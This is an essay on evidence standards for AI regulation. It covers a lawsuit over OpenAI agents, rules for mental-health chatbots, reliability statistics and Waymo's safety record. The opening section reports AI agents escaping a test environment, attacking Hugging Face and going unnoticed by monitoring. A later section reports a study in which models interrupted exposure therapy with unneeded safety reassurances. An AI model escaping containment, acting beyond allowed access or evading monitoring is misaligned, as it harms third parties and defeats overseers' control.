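On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an attack that the company's AI agents had carried out in July. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring. Yet according to the complaint, it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI has also admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint.

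The state relies on two laws, one against unfair competition, which covers misleading statements, and one against public nuisances. Neither seems to require a general finding that OpenAI's models are unsafe. The court can ask whether the company's monitoring matched its description and whether the attack was foreseeable. Both questions concern past events, so records and witnesses can help answer them. This is an advantage of enforcement after harm, because a court does not have to predict everything a model might do.

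Legal action is also slow. The attorney general's office served a subpoena in late September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, California Attorney General's Office, 2026) and sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. If the problem is that widespread, suing one company does little to protect the public from the other labs.

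The case is also a problem for supporters of approval before release, because the agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent the attack. The complaint says that OpenAI deliberately omits from its experiments some safeguards that it builds into its public products. The attack also gives little support to an argument about misuse, since OpenAI says the agents were not instructed to attack anyone. Both the model's abilities and a weak test environment contributed to the harm.

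Lawsuits can also give companies a reason not to look for problems. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if a developer discovers its model is useful for hacking and cannot prevent this, it would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a hacking tool, so it may prefer not to find out. The attorney general accuses OpenAI of withholding details of the full set of incidents it knows about, so even a state with subpoena power can struggle to get evidence after the fact.

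### When demands for evidence block regulation

Governments can face a burden of proof too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that if no one can show in advance that a frontier model is safe, it may be just as hard to show that it is dangerous, and a government that must prove danger before it regulates will do nothing. The paper cites members of Congress who opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024 because there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that policy must rest on empirical evidence.

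They also quote a book in which Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people across most tasks) because no past data exist to calibrate them. Narayanan and Kapoor thus doubt both that testing a model can show it is safe and that anyone can calculate how dangerous future systems will be. These positions are consistent, but if both are right, the outcome depends almost entirely on which side has the burden of proof.

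Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence is biased towards finding little harm. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, fixed Bing Chat after it threatened users in 2023 but never published a report on the cause. A system at risk of a rare disaster can also have a clean record until the disaster happens, as the space shuttle Challenger did before it exploded after nine successful launches. And an industry can demand more evidence just to gain time. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

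The tobacco comparison is imperfect. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor was asking for more evidence when there was already a great deal. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, and some people who ask for evidence about them are not stalling.

Casper and colleagues respond by distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do, from process rules, which govern how the developer does it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a ban, but they think it is also a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering frontier models with the government, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting serious incidents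 and protecting whistleblowers.

These rules would also help reduce developers' incentive to ignore risks. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw could help the other side in court. If every developer had to document risks, and courts could compare its records with those of its competitors, sparse records would look bad. Developers may object that the records will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that lawmakers would then be acting on evidence, as the developers' allies have asked them to. But a developer could file every report on time and still release a dangerous model, and the proposals set no level of evidence at which a government should stop the release.

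## Safe and effective for which use, and compared with what

Before a government can set the level of evidence required to release an AI system, it has to decide which use the system should be safe and effective for, and what to compare its performance with. Both choices are difficult for chatbots that people turn to for emotional support. Researchers have run a randomised trial of a chatbot built for therapy, but far more people confide in general assistants that their makers do not offer as treatment.

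### How a product gets its intended use

In US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, with some exceptions. The FDA briefing paper *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) explains that the agency infers this intent from what the maker says, how it designed the product and how it distributes it. A trial needs a condition, a group of patients and a result to measure, and these come from the intended use. A researcher can test whether software relieves depression in adults who are not in therapy, but nobody can design a trial to show that a "general assistant" works, because that description specifies none of the three.

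A company's claims about its software can change the software's legal status without any change to the code. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) gives an example in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), its guidance on software that listens to medical appointments. A program that summarises the conversation for the doctor to check is not a medical device, but the same program becomes one if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes".

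Under the same guidance, a disclaimer does not cancel a medical claim, but a developer can stay outside the device rules by making no medical claims. In *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), the MHRA wrote that general-purpose models offered without such claims were unlikely to qualify as devices. Its 2026 guidance adds that misuse by users does not in itself give a product a new purpose. A chatbot can therefore remain a general assistant in law even if someone regularly uses it as a therapist.

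OpenAI came close to offering a regulated medical device in January 2026 with ChatGPT Health, which answers questions using health records that people upload. OpenAI says in its marketing that the product is not a diagnostic tool. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, a commentary from Harvard's health law centre, argues that such statements do not exempt a product from FDA regulation. Pye (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* that OpenAI launched the product in the United States but held it back from the UK and the European Union while it worked on compliance there.

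The FDA also leaves many low-risk wellness products alone, and it revised its guidance for them on January 6, 2026. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) lists relaxation and stress management among the claims that sellers can make for such products. A chatbot sold for managing stress may therefore need no review, while one sold for treating an anxiety disorder does need it, even if their conversations are much the same.

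On the same day, the FDA revised its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. The agency had held that such software could avoid device rules only if it offered a list of treatments. According to Mondaq's *FDA issues key guidance updates for digital health and wellness*, it now does not plan to enforce those rules against some software that recommends a single option, such as one antibiotic for a doctor to consider. *Digital Health Policy*, an analysis by the law firm Foley & Lardner, describes both guidance documents as relaxing restrictions. A product with a wellness label can still come under FDA oversight because of its claims or functions, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*.

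Critics doubt that wellness can be kept separate from treatment. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records a dispute about this at a meeting of the agency's outside advisers. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research group, argued that the categories overlap and that a vulnerable user may move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. A psychologist at Slingshot AI, which makes a support app called Ash, replied in effect that existing rules already deal with the main risks of wellness tools. He said that Ash repeatedly tells users it cannot diagnose them. But a user's condition can worsen during a conversation while the app's label stays the same.

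### Therabot and the chatbots people already use

Researchers at Dartmouth College have been developing Therabot, a therapy chatbot, since 2019. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the project, told the FDA's advisers that early versions trained on support forums and therapy transcripts gave unsafe or ineffective replies. His team then had experts write training conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which patients learn to question unhelpful thoughts and change habits.

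*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau et al., 2025) describes a trial of the chatbot Therabot with 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to unlimited use of Therabot for four weeks and the other 104 to a waiting list.

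Among people using Therabot, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51%, anxiety symptoms by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). These figures probably overstate the chatbot's effect, because some people with depression improve without treatment. A fairer measure is how much more the Therabot group improved than people on the waiting list. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reported that the Therabot group improved more for all three conditions.

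During the Therabot trial, however, software also looked for signs of a crisis, and staff monitored every message in near real time. Heinz and colleagues report that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and corrected 13 of Therabot's replies. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a later study of another chatbot, describes the Therabot trial as having had no adverse events. That is reassuring about Therabot with clinicians watching, but it is weak evidence that Therabot is safe alone, because nobody knows what would have happened if staff had not intervened. Heinz and colleagues themselves warn that generative AI without clinical oversight can endanger people in a crisis.

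Most people who use chatbots for support have no such protection. Williams and colleagues cite survey evidence that about half of language model users with an ongoing mental health condition turn to the models for help. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* reports an estimate that 1.2 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal intent. At the FDA meeting, two academic researchers presented evidence that general models can reinforce delusions and assist with self-harm. Therabot's good results and the general models' failures concern different products, so neither shows whether the other product is safe.

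### The FDA's hypothetical therapist

The FDA's advisers met on November 6, 2025, to discuss what evidence a therapy chatbot would need. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none for mental health. The chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on widely available general tools, so it set aside most of the chatbots people were using for support.

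The FDA asked the committee to imagine a patient with diagnosed depression who has become tearful under stress. She keeps refusing therapy but is willing to try software, so her doctor prescribes a chatbot for her to use at home. The agency then changed who could get the chatbot and what it would do. The table lists the committee's main responses, as the FDA summarised them.

| Use | What the committee wanted |
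|---|---|
| Prescription treatment for adults with diagnosed depression who are not in therapy | A tougher comparison than a waiting list, few excluded patients, measures of daily functioning, a count of missed emergencies, and early testing under clinicians |
| Sale without prescription to people already diagnosed | Mild cases only, with evidence as strong as for supervised use, proof of diagnosis and long-term safety data |
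| Diagnosing and treating depression without a clinician | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, extensive randomised trials, and a way to stop or hand over uncertain cases |
| Doing the same for several conditions related to sadness | A very high bar, including years of further research |
| Prescription treatment for people aged 21 or under | Large trials in young people and continuous oversight by clinicians |

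The underlying model could be the same in every row, but the claims differ, so the evidence must differ too. A general assistant most resembles the fourth row, because anyone can open it without a diagnosis and talk about any kind of distress. Many of its users may also be teenagers. By the committee's reasoning, it would need some of the strongest evidence, but it may not have to provide any because its maker claims no medical use.

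Data & Society, a research institute, raised this problem with the agency a month later. In *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025) drew on research into how people use chatbots for emotional support. They found that language models regularly function as mental health tools, whatever their developers call them, and said that many developers deliberately describe their products as wellness or companionship tools to avoid device rules. They argued that a wellness label no longer reflects the risks of a chatbot that looks and acts like therapy.

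### Which uses should count

Regulators could keep judging each product for the use its developer names, which gives researchers a claim they can test, as they did with Therabot. Jacobson warned the committee against defining the use too narrowly, since many patients have several conditions at once. The larger weakness is that the developer chooses the use. A company that spends years on a trial of a depression treatment faces a review, while a competitor that lets people discuss depression with a general assistant may not.

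A stricter approach would hold developers responsible for uses they can foresee. The MHRA already expects makers of medical scribes to reduce the risks of foreseeable misuse through design before relying on warnings. Extending this to general assistants would be reasonable where the developer can see how people use its product. Such a developer would know about therapy-like use, whatever its terms of service say.

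The objection is that people can foreseeably use a general assistant for almost anything, and no company can run a trial for each use. A regulator would need a cut-off, and might ask for evidence once a million people a week use a chatbot for some medical purpose, or sooner if mistakes could kill. It would also have to revisit which uses need evidence, because language model devices may drift beyond their intended purpose, as the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) reported from a testing programme.

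If a developer learns that people are getting diagnoses from its general-information model, Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), requires it to block health advice or stop supplying the product until it has approval for that use. *Same rules, smarter tools* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Allens, notes that this has prompted debate among developers of general-purpose tools.

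A developer can demonstrate that a restriction works, for example by running 1,000 test conversations in which people ask for a diagnosis and counting how often the chatbot gives one. But it is hard to say where health advice begins. A woman who says she has not slept properly since her divorce may want company, practical tips or treatment for depression. A filter strict enough to catch every medical question would turn her away, and she might have nobody else to talk to, so the developer could prove that the filter works without showing that she is better off.

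For general assistants, judging foreseeable use seems the best of these options, as long as regulators focus on uses that are common or dangerous. Restrictions make more sense for behaviour of little value to users. The researchers who criticised general models at the FDA meeting said many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. A developer could block that claim without denying anyone help.

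### Better than what?

Even when an AI's use is precisely defined, the standard it must meet is still open. Suppose a company offers adults a support chatbot that, in tests, misses 80 of every 1,000 messages that show signs of suicidal intent (the figures are invented). Whether that is good enough depends on what the chatbot is compared with.

| Comparator | Missed per 1,000 | Does the chatbot pass? |
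|---|---|---|
| Trained crisis counsellors | 50 | No |
| The company's previous chatbot | 120 | Yes |
| No service | 1,000 | Yes |
| A fixed limit | 20 | No |

The Blueprint chose human performance as its standard, and Waymo similarly compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers. Jacobson also defended this standard to the FDA's advisers, cautioning them against expecting perfection. The comparison is intuitive when a machine replaces a person, but the result depends on which people do the work and under what conditions. An experienced counsellor with an hour to spare may notice far more than a tired one handling several conversations at once.

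Making a comparison fairer in one respect can also make it less realistic. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* describes a randomised trial in which young adults received CBT from either a chatbot or a person. The researchers let participants use the chatbot only during scheduled sessions, to keep the timing of treatment consistent. This removed one of a chatbot's main advantages, its availability at any hour. The trial also used a GPT-3.5 model available in October 2023, so its results are weak evidence about current systems.

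Most AI devices take the easier FDA route, 510(k), which is for devices of low to moderate risk. A company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, meaning that it is as safe and effective. A device in the same risk range with nothing similar on the market goes through De Novo. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which does not rely on comparison with an earlier product.

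Comparing a new product with one already accepted saves companies from repeating old studies, but it makes later decisions depend on the evidence for the first product. If the FDA accepted a therapy chatbot on thin evidence, later companies could compare their own chatbots with it. Small losses could also add up. Suppose each new chatbot is allowed to miss up to 10% more emergencies than the one before, because a study of affordable size cannot rule out a difference that small. Starting from 80 misses per 1,000, the fifth successor could miss 129, even though every chatbot had passed. A regulator could prevent this by also comparing each product with the original.

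Zuckerman told the FDA's advisers that 510(k) review was inappropriate for AI mental health tools and that the other review routes should require randomised trials. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen said the agency had previously cleared digital devices on limited evidence.

An earlier product can still be a useful comparator for a narrow question. In *Safety and User Experience*, researchers gave 160 people either a version of the Woebot app with generative AI or the older, rule-based version. Neither the participants nor the researchers were supposed to know who had which. The design isolates the effect of adding generative AI over two weeks, but it cannot show that either version is good enough to sell. The FDA had not evaluated either version.

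Therabot's trial compared it with a waiting list, which offered people no new service. Almost 75% of the people in the Therabot group were receiving no other treatment, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), so the waiting list fairly represented what many of them would otherwise have had. But a waiting list is also easy to beat, because people often feel better when someone pays attention to them or when they expect to improve. The FDA therefore favours a sham treatment that matches the real one in everything except the therapeutic part. For Therabot, that might be a chatbot that holds friendly conversations but uses no CBT.

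Waiting lists are a weak comparison, which may help explain why experts disagreed about the evidence. Months after Therabot's results came out, Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the committee that there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI could deliver mental health treatment.

Offering no service also avoids the risk that a chatbot will say something harmful. If the chatbot in the table encourages self-harm in three of every 1,000 conversations, it is worse than no service on that measure, and someone has to weigh that harm against the benefit of detecting 920 emergencies that would otherwise have been missed.

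A fixed limit keeps poor existing care from setting the standard for what is acceptable. It suits harms that nobody should accept in exchange for convenience, such as instructions for suicide. But a fixed limit can keep out something better than what people have now. With a limit of 20 misses per 1,000, the regulator in the example would reject the trained counsellors too.

### What an average can hide

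The right comparator may differ from one user to the next. Suppose 1,000 people with depression start using a chatbot, and researchers measure their symptoms on a 27-point scale. For 800 of them the alternative was no treatment, and the chatbot leaves them three points better off than they would have been. The other 200 stopped seeing a therapist to use it, and they are two points worse off than if they had continued. The average benefit is two points, which looks like a success. A trial against a waiting list would show a three-point benefit and miss the harm to the 200 who left therapy.

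The company could run a second trial among people who already have a therapist. It could also track how many users stop therapy after they start using the chatbot. If the share rose above 60%, the average effect would become harmful, even though the chatbot had not changed.

Averages can also hide poor performance in the most serious cases. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 250 therapy scenarios, of which only six involved an imminent risk of suicide or self-harm. One model, Qwen 3.5, averaged about 0.65 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness overall. It scored 0.33 on those six scenarios, but leaving them out would raise its average only to 0.66. Six cases are far too few to give a reliable failure rate, but they show why a regulator should ask for results by severity.

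### When a safeguard gets in the way of treatment

Suhas and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether training that makes a chatbot safer in general makes it worse at therapy. They tested the models on prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which the patient recounts a traumatic memory in detail and stays with the distress, learning that it is bearable. A therapist who interrupts to offer comfort can undo this by helping the patient avoid the memory.

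The models interrupted often. In one scenario, a patient relives a car crash, shaking as she describes the oncoming traffic. A therapist following the protocol would only ask her to rate her distress. Two of the models told her she was safe and asked her to breathe slowly or feel her feet on the floor, and one of them also mentioned emergency services. Three of the four models used the phrase "you are safe" in 34% to 42% of their replies. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite sometimes treated a memory as a current emergency, and told a patient recalling a hostage situation to follow the instructions of the authorities at the scene.

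Most of these replies would score well on an ordinary safety test. Three of the models scored almost perfectly for acknowledging the patient's distress, so a test of warmth would have missed the problem. Whether a reply is a mistake depends on the intended use. Someone who describes an assault to a general assistant may not be in therapy, so offering a crisis line may be the right response. In a product sold for exposure therapy, the same reply could stop the treatment from working.

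The experiment does not show that safety training caused the interruptions, because it did not compare versions of the same model with and without that training. The graders were also language models. One gave the replies an average score of 0.52 for therapeutic appropriateness and another gave the same replies 0.90, and human clinicians might have agreed with either score.

In a second test, the researchers added a statement such as "I've been having thoughts of hurting myself" to an ordinary worry about work or housework in 29 CBT exercises. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had done best at exposure therapy, often completed the exercise and then added a safety check. At least one grader flagged this in 31% of cases, and the scoring treated it as interference, though many therapists would surely ask a follow-up question after hearing such a statement. Qwen and Gemini, which had often interrupted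 exposure therapy, continued the exercises with almost no loss of quality. The paper's scores do not support its claim that the models ranked in the same order in both tests.

A developer cannot assume that a safeguard is harmless, and a regulator that counts only dangerous replies may reward a chatbot for abandoning treatment. Tests of a therapy product should measure both the emergencies a safeguard catches and the therapy sessions it disrupts.

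### What would settle these disagreements

The dispute over intended use is partly about facts that developers could supply. They could report how many people use their chatbots for therapy-like support, how many of those people are under 18 and how often the conversations involve a crisis. Judging each product by its stated use would be easier to defend if these numbers were tiny, while large numbers would strengthen the case for testing foreseeable uses. Australia could study the effects of restrictions by finding out whether people go to a doctor, switch to another chatbot or get no help when a chatbot refuses their health questions.

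A larger trial could settle much of the dispute about comparators. Researchers could randomly assign people to a therapy chatbot, a general assistant, a sham chatbot or a human therapist, and record what care each person would otherwise have had. They would need to follow people for longer than four weeks, report results separately for the most severe cases, and decide beforehand how large a difference matters to patients.

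Researchers could measure a safeguard's drawbacks by randomly switching it on or off in supervised therapy sessions, with a clinician ready to step in, and comparing patients' recovery and the number of emergencies missed. Suhas and colleagues lacked this comparison.

A trial cannot settle whether a chatbot should be on sale if it is worse than a good therapist but better than nothing. People who cannot find a therapist may reasonably disagree on this with people who might lose one.

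## How much testing a safety claim needs

Once a regulator has settled on a use and a comparator, a developer has to run enough tests to show that its system meets the standard. The number of tests depends mainly on how rare the failure is supposed to be. For the rarest failures, a developer would need more tests than anyone could run before release.

### What a clean test shows

Even a test with no failures does not show that a system's failure rate is zero, because a rare fault may not have come up.

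Let p be the chance of failure in one trial. The chance that a trial succeeds is then 1 − p, and if the trials are independent, the chance that all n of them succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore the value of p that solves

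(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

By this "rule of three", 300 clean trials show that a system fails less than once in 100 trials. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials. Even that rate may be too high for a popular product. At one failure per million conversations, a chatbot that has a billion conversations a week fails 1,000 times a week.

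A company could generate 3 million test conversations fairly easily, but checking them at one minute each would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. The company would probably have another AI do most of the grading, and every failure the grader missed would make the system look safer than it is.

A test can also allow a few failures. If m is the expected number of failures, the chance of seeing none is about e⁻ᵐ and the chance of seeing exactly one is about m × e⁻ᵐ. A company that allows one failure needs these two chances to add up to 0.05, which happens when m is about 4.74. The same method gives the other rows of the table.

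| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below one in a million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 17.0 million |

The shortest test costs the least, but it often fails products that meet the requirement. Suppose a chatbot fails once in 2 million conversations, which is half the allowed rate. It has only a 22% chance of passing the shortest test, which requires 3 million trials without a failure, compared with about 76% for the longest test in the table.

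The company has to choose its test in advance. If it plans on 3 million trials, sees one failure and extends the test to 4.7 million, it gets a second chance to pass. A chatbot that fails exactly once in a million conversations would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and more often if the company kept extending the test.

### When 3,000 prompts are not 3,000 trials

These figures assume independent trials, and test prompts often are not independent. Suppose a company writes 30 versions of each of 100 situations, for a total of 3,000 prompts. If the chatbot always responds the same way to every version of a situation, the company has effectively run only 100 trials. Finding no failures then shows a failure rate below 3 in 100, rather than below 1 in 1,000.

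The effective number of trials is usually somewhere in between. Survey statisticians estimate it by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the number of prompts in each group and ρ is how closely results within a group agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical. With a ρ of 0.5, the 3,000 prompts count as about 194 independent trials, and the limit is about 1.5 in 100.

The trials also have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a program's reliability depends on where it is used. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and engineers had no way to use a result from one setting to predict reliability in another.

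### Failures too rare to test for

Aircraft engineers learned decades ago that some safety requirements are too strict to verify by testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If a computer just met this requirement, engineers testing one copy around the clock would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

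The engineers would not learn much from one failure, either. If a test stopped at the first failure and rejected a good computer only 5% of the time, it would accept a computer that failed ten times as often in more than half of cases. To cut the chance of accepting the worse computer to about 1%, the engineers would have to wait for three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

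The requirement is so strict because there are so many flights. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Fixing bugs during the test does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight computer's standard, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them helps less. In a military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold from the 40th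 failure to the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

Another idea is to combine several imperfect programs. If each of three programs fails once in 10,000 hours, and they fail independently, two of them should fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every program.

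AI developers who stack safeguards face the same difficulty. If each of two filters misses one harmful request in 1,000, together they miss one in a million only if their mistakes are unrelated. A request in an obscure dialect might get past both. To show the one-in-a-million rate directly, the developer would again need about 3 million harmful test requests.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day in use and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. Chatbots partly fit this exception, since a company can run thousands of copies at once. Flight software usually needs expensive hardware, so engineers have rarely been able to test more than ten copies at once. But Butler and Finelli also warn that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it,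 which is certainly true of a long conversation about someone's health.

### What a clean record predicts

The rule of three gives a limit on the failure rate, but not the chance that a system will keep working. To estimate that chance, Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in.

Their observer starts from ignorance and treats every possible failure rate, λ, as equally likely. If failures strike at random, the chance of t hours without one is e^(−λt). After t clean hours, the observer's belief in each rate has the density t × e^(−λt), so high rates have become much less plausible. To find the chance of another s hours without failure, the observer averages e^(−λs) over all the rates, weighted by that belief:

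∫ t × e^(−λt) × e^(−λs) dλ = t / (t + s)

A system that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running that long again without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 95% chance of lasting another 53 hours, an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and only about a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. An even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires observing the system for a billion failure-free hours first.

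Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting belief is unrealistic, because nobody thinks a terrible failure rate is as likely as a tiny one. Other starting beliefs give different numbers, but unless the observer has very strong reasons for optimism, they still leave a gap of several orders of magnitude between what engineers can learn from testing and what they need to know.

### What earlier evidence has to carry

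Strong earlier evidence that a system is safe can shorten a test. In the simplest case, that evidence is worth b clean trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate after n new clean trials is 3/(b + n). A company with evidence worth 2 million clean trials can therefore show a rate below one in a million with 1 million new clean trials. But two thirds of its case then depends on the earlier evidence, so reviewers need to examine that evidence as closely as the test.

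In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an engineer wants to be 50% confident that a system will run for a million hours but is willing to test it for only 1,000. One starting belief that would justify 50% confidence after the test already gives the system a 46% chance of lasting a million hours. The test adds only four percentage points, so almost all of the engineer's confidence comes from the starting belief.

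A developer might base such a belief on its track record. With no other evidence, after n successes in n projects the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company whose last eight models all proved safe could therefore put the chance that the ninth is unsafe at 10%, far above one in a million. The formula also applies only if the ninth model is similar to the other eight. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are, and a frontier developer usually releases a new model because it can do things the old one could not.

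Engineers still have not found a way round the difficulty of showing extremely high reliability through statistical testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, acknowledges that this is very difficult, even though it highly recommends statistical testing for systems in its most demanding class.

### Driverless cars

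Driverless cars are a good test of these ideas, because people have kept records of human crashes for decades and each mile driven is roughly a trial. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they are safe.

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If driverless cars covered 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death, their makers could be 95% confident that the cars' death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

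Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer. If their true death rate is 20% lower than the human one, a test of 5 billion miles has an even chance of showing an improvement. An 80% chance takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries.

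*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two companies based their estimates on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection matters most for very safe cars. For a car with 80% fewer deaths, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 177 million miles of testing, less than the 275 million that even a car with no deaths would need.

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has since driven almost that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

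| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The first row amounts to about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. With that many crashes, chance could move the 82% by only about three points either way. The difference is so large that Waymo did not need billions of miles to show it.

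A bigger worry is that the two columns may not count the same things. Waymo has to report its crashes to the federal road safety agency, including many that a human driver would never report. The human figures come from police reports in the same areas, and Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury crash figure would still be about 74% lower than the human one.

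Researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety made a separate comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They read the reports of Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 75%. They had to rely on Waymo for the mileage because no national rule requires companies to disclose it.

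Teoh and colleagues also found that about half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty. Since an empty car has no passengers who could be injured, part of the gap in injuries comes from how robotaxis operate rather than how well they drive.

### Why deaths are harder to judge

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. In the same areas, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. A fleet with the same rate as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

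The longer record is closer to being useful. In 271 million miles, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes if the same rate applied in all five areas. Waymo could then claim a lower rate with 95% confidence if its cars had been in no more than one fatal crash. With two, the upper limit on its rate would be 2.3 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. Waymo's headline figures do not show how many fatal crashes its cars were in, because they combine deaths with serious injuries.

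The answer also depends on the benchmark. Kalra and Paddock used the national rate, which counts deaths on all roads, while Teoh and colleagues counted every vehicle involved in a fatal crash on roads other than freeways. Against the national rate, the record would fall slightly short of the 275 million miles needed even if it included no deaths.

### What an average can miss

Waymo's overall figure combines very different situations. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The figure also leaves some situations out, since Waymo excludes freeways from its human benchmark and its current cities get little snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) cautioned that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

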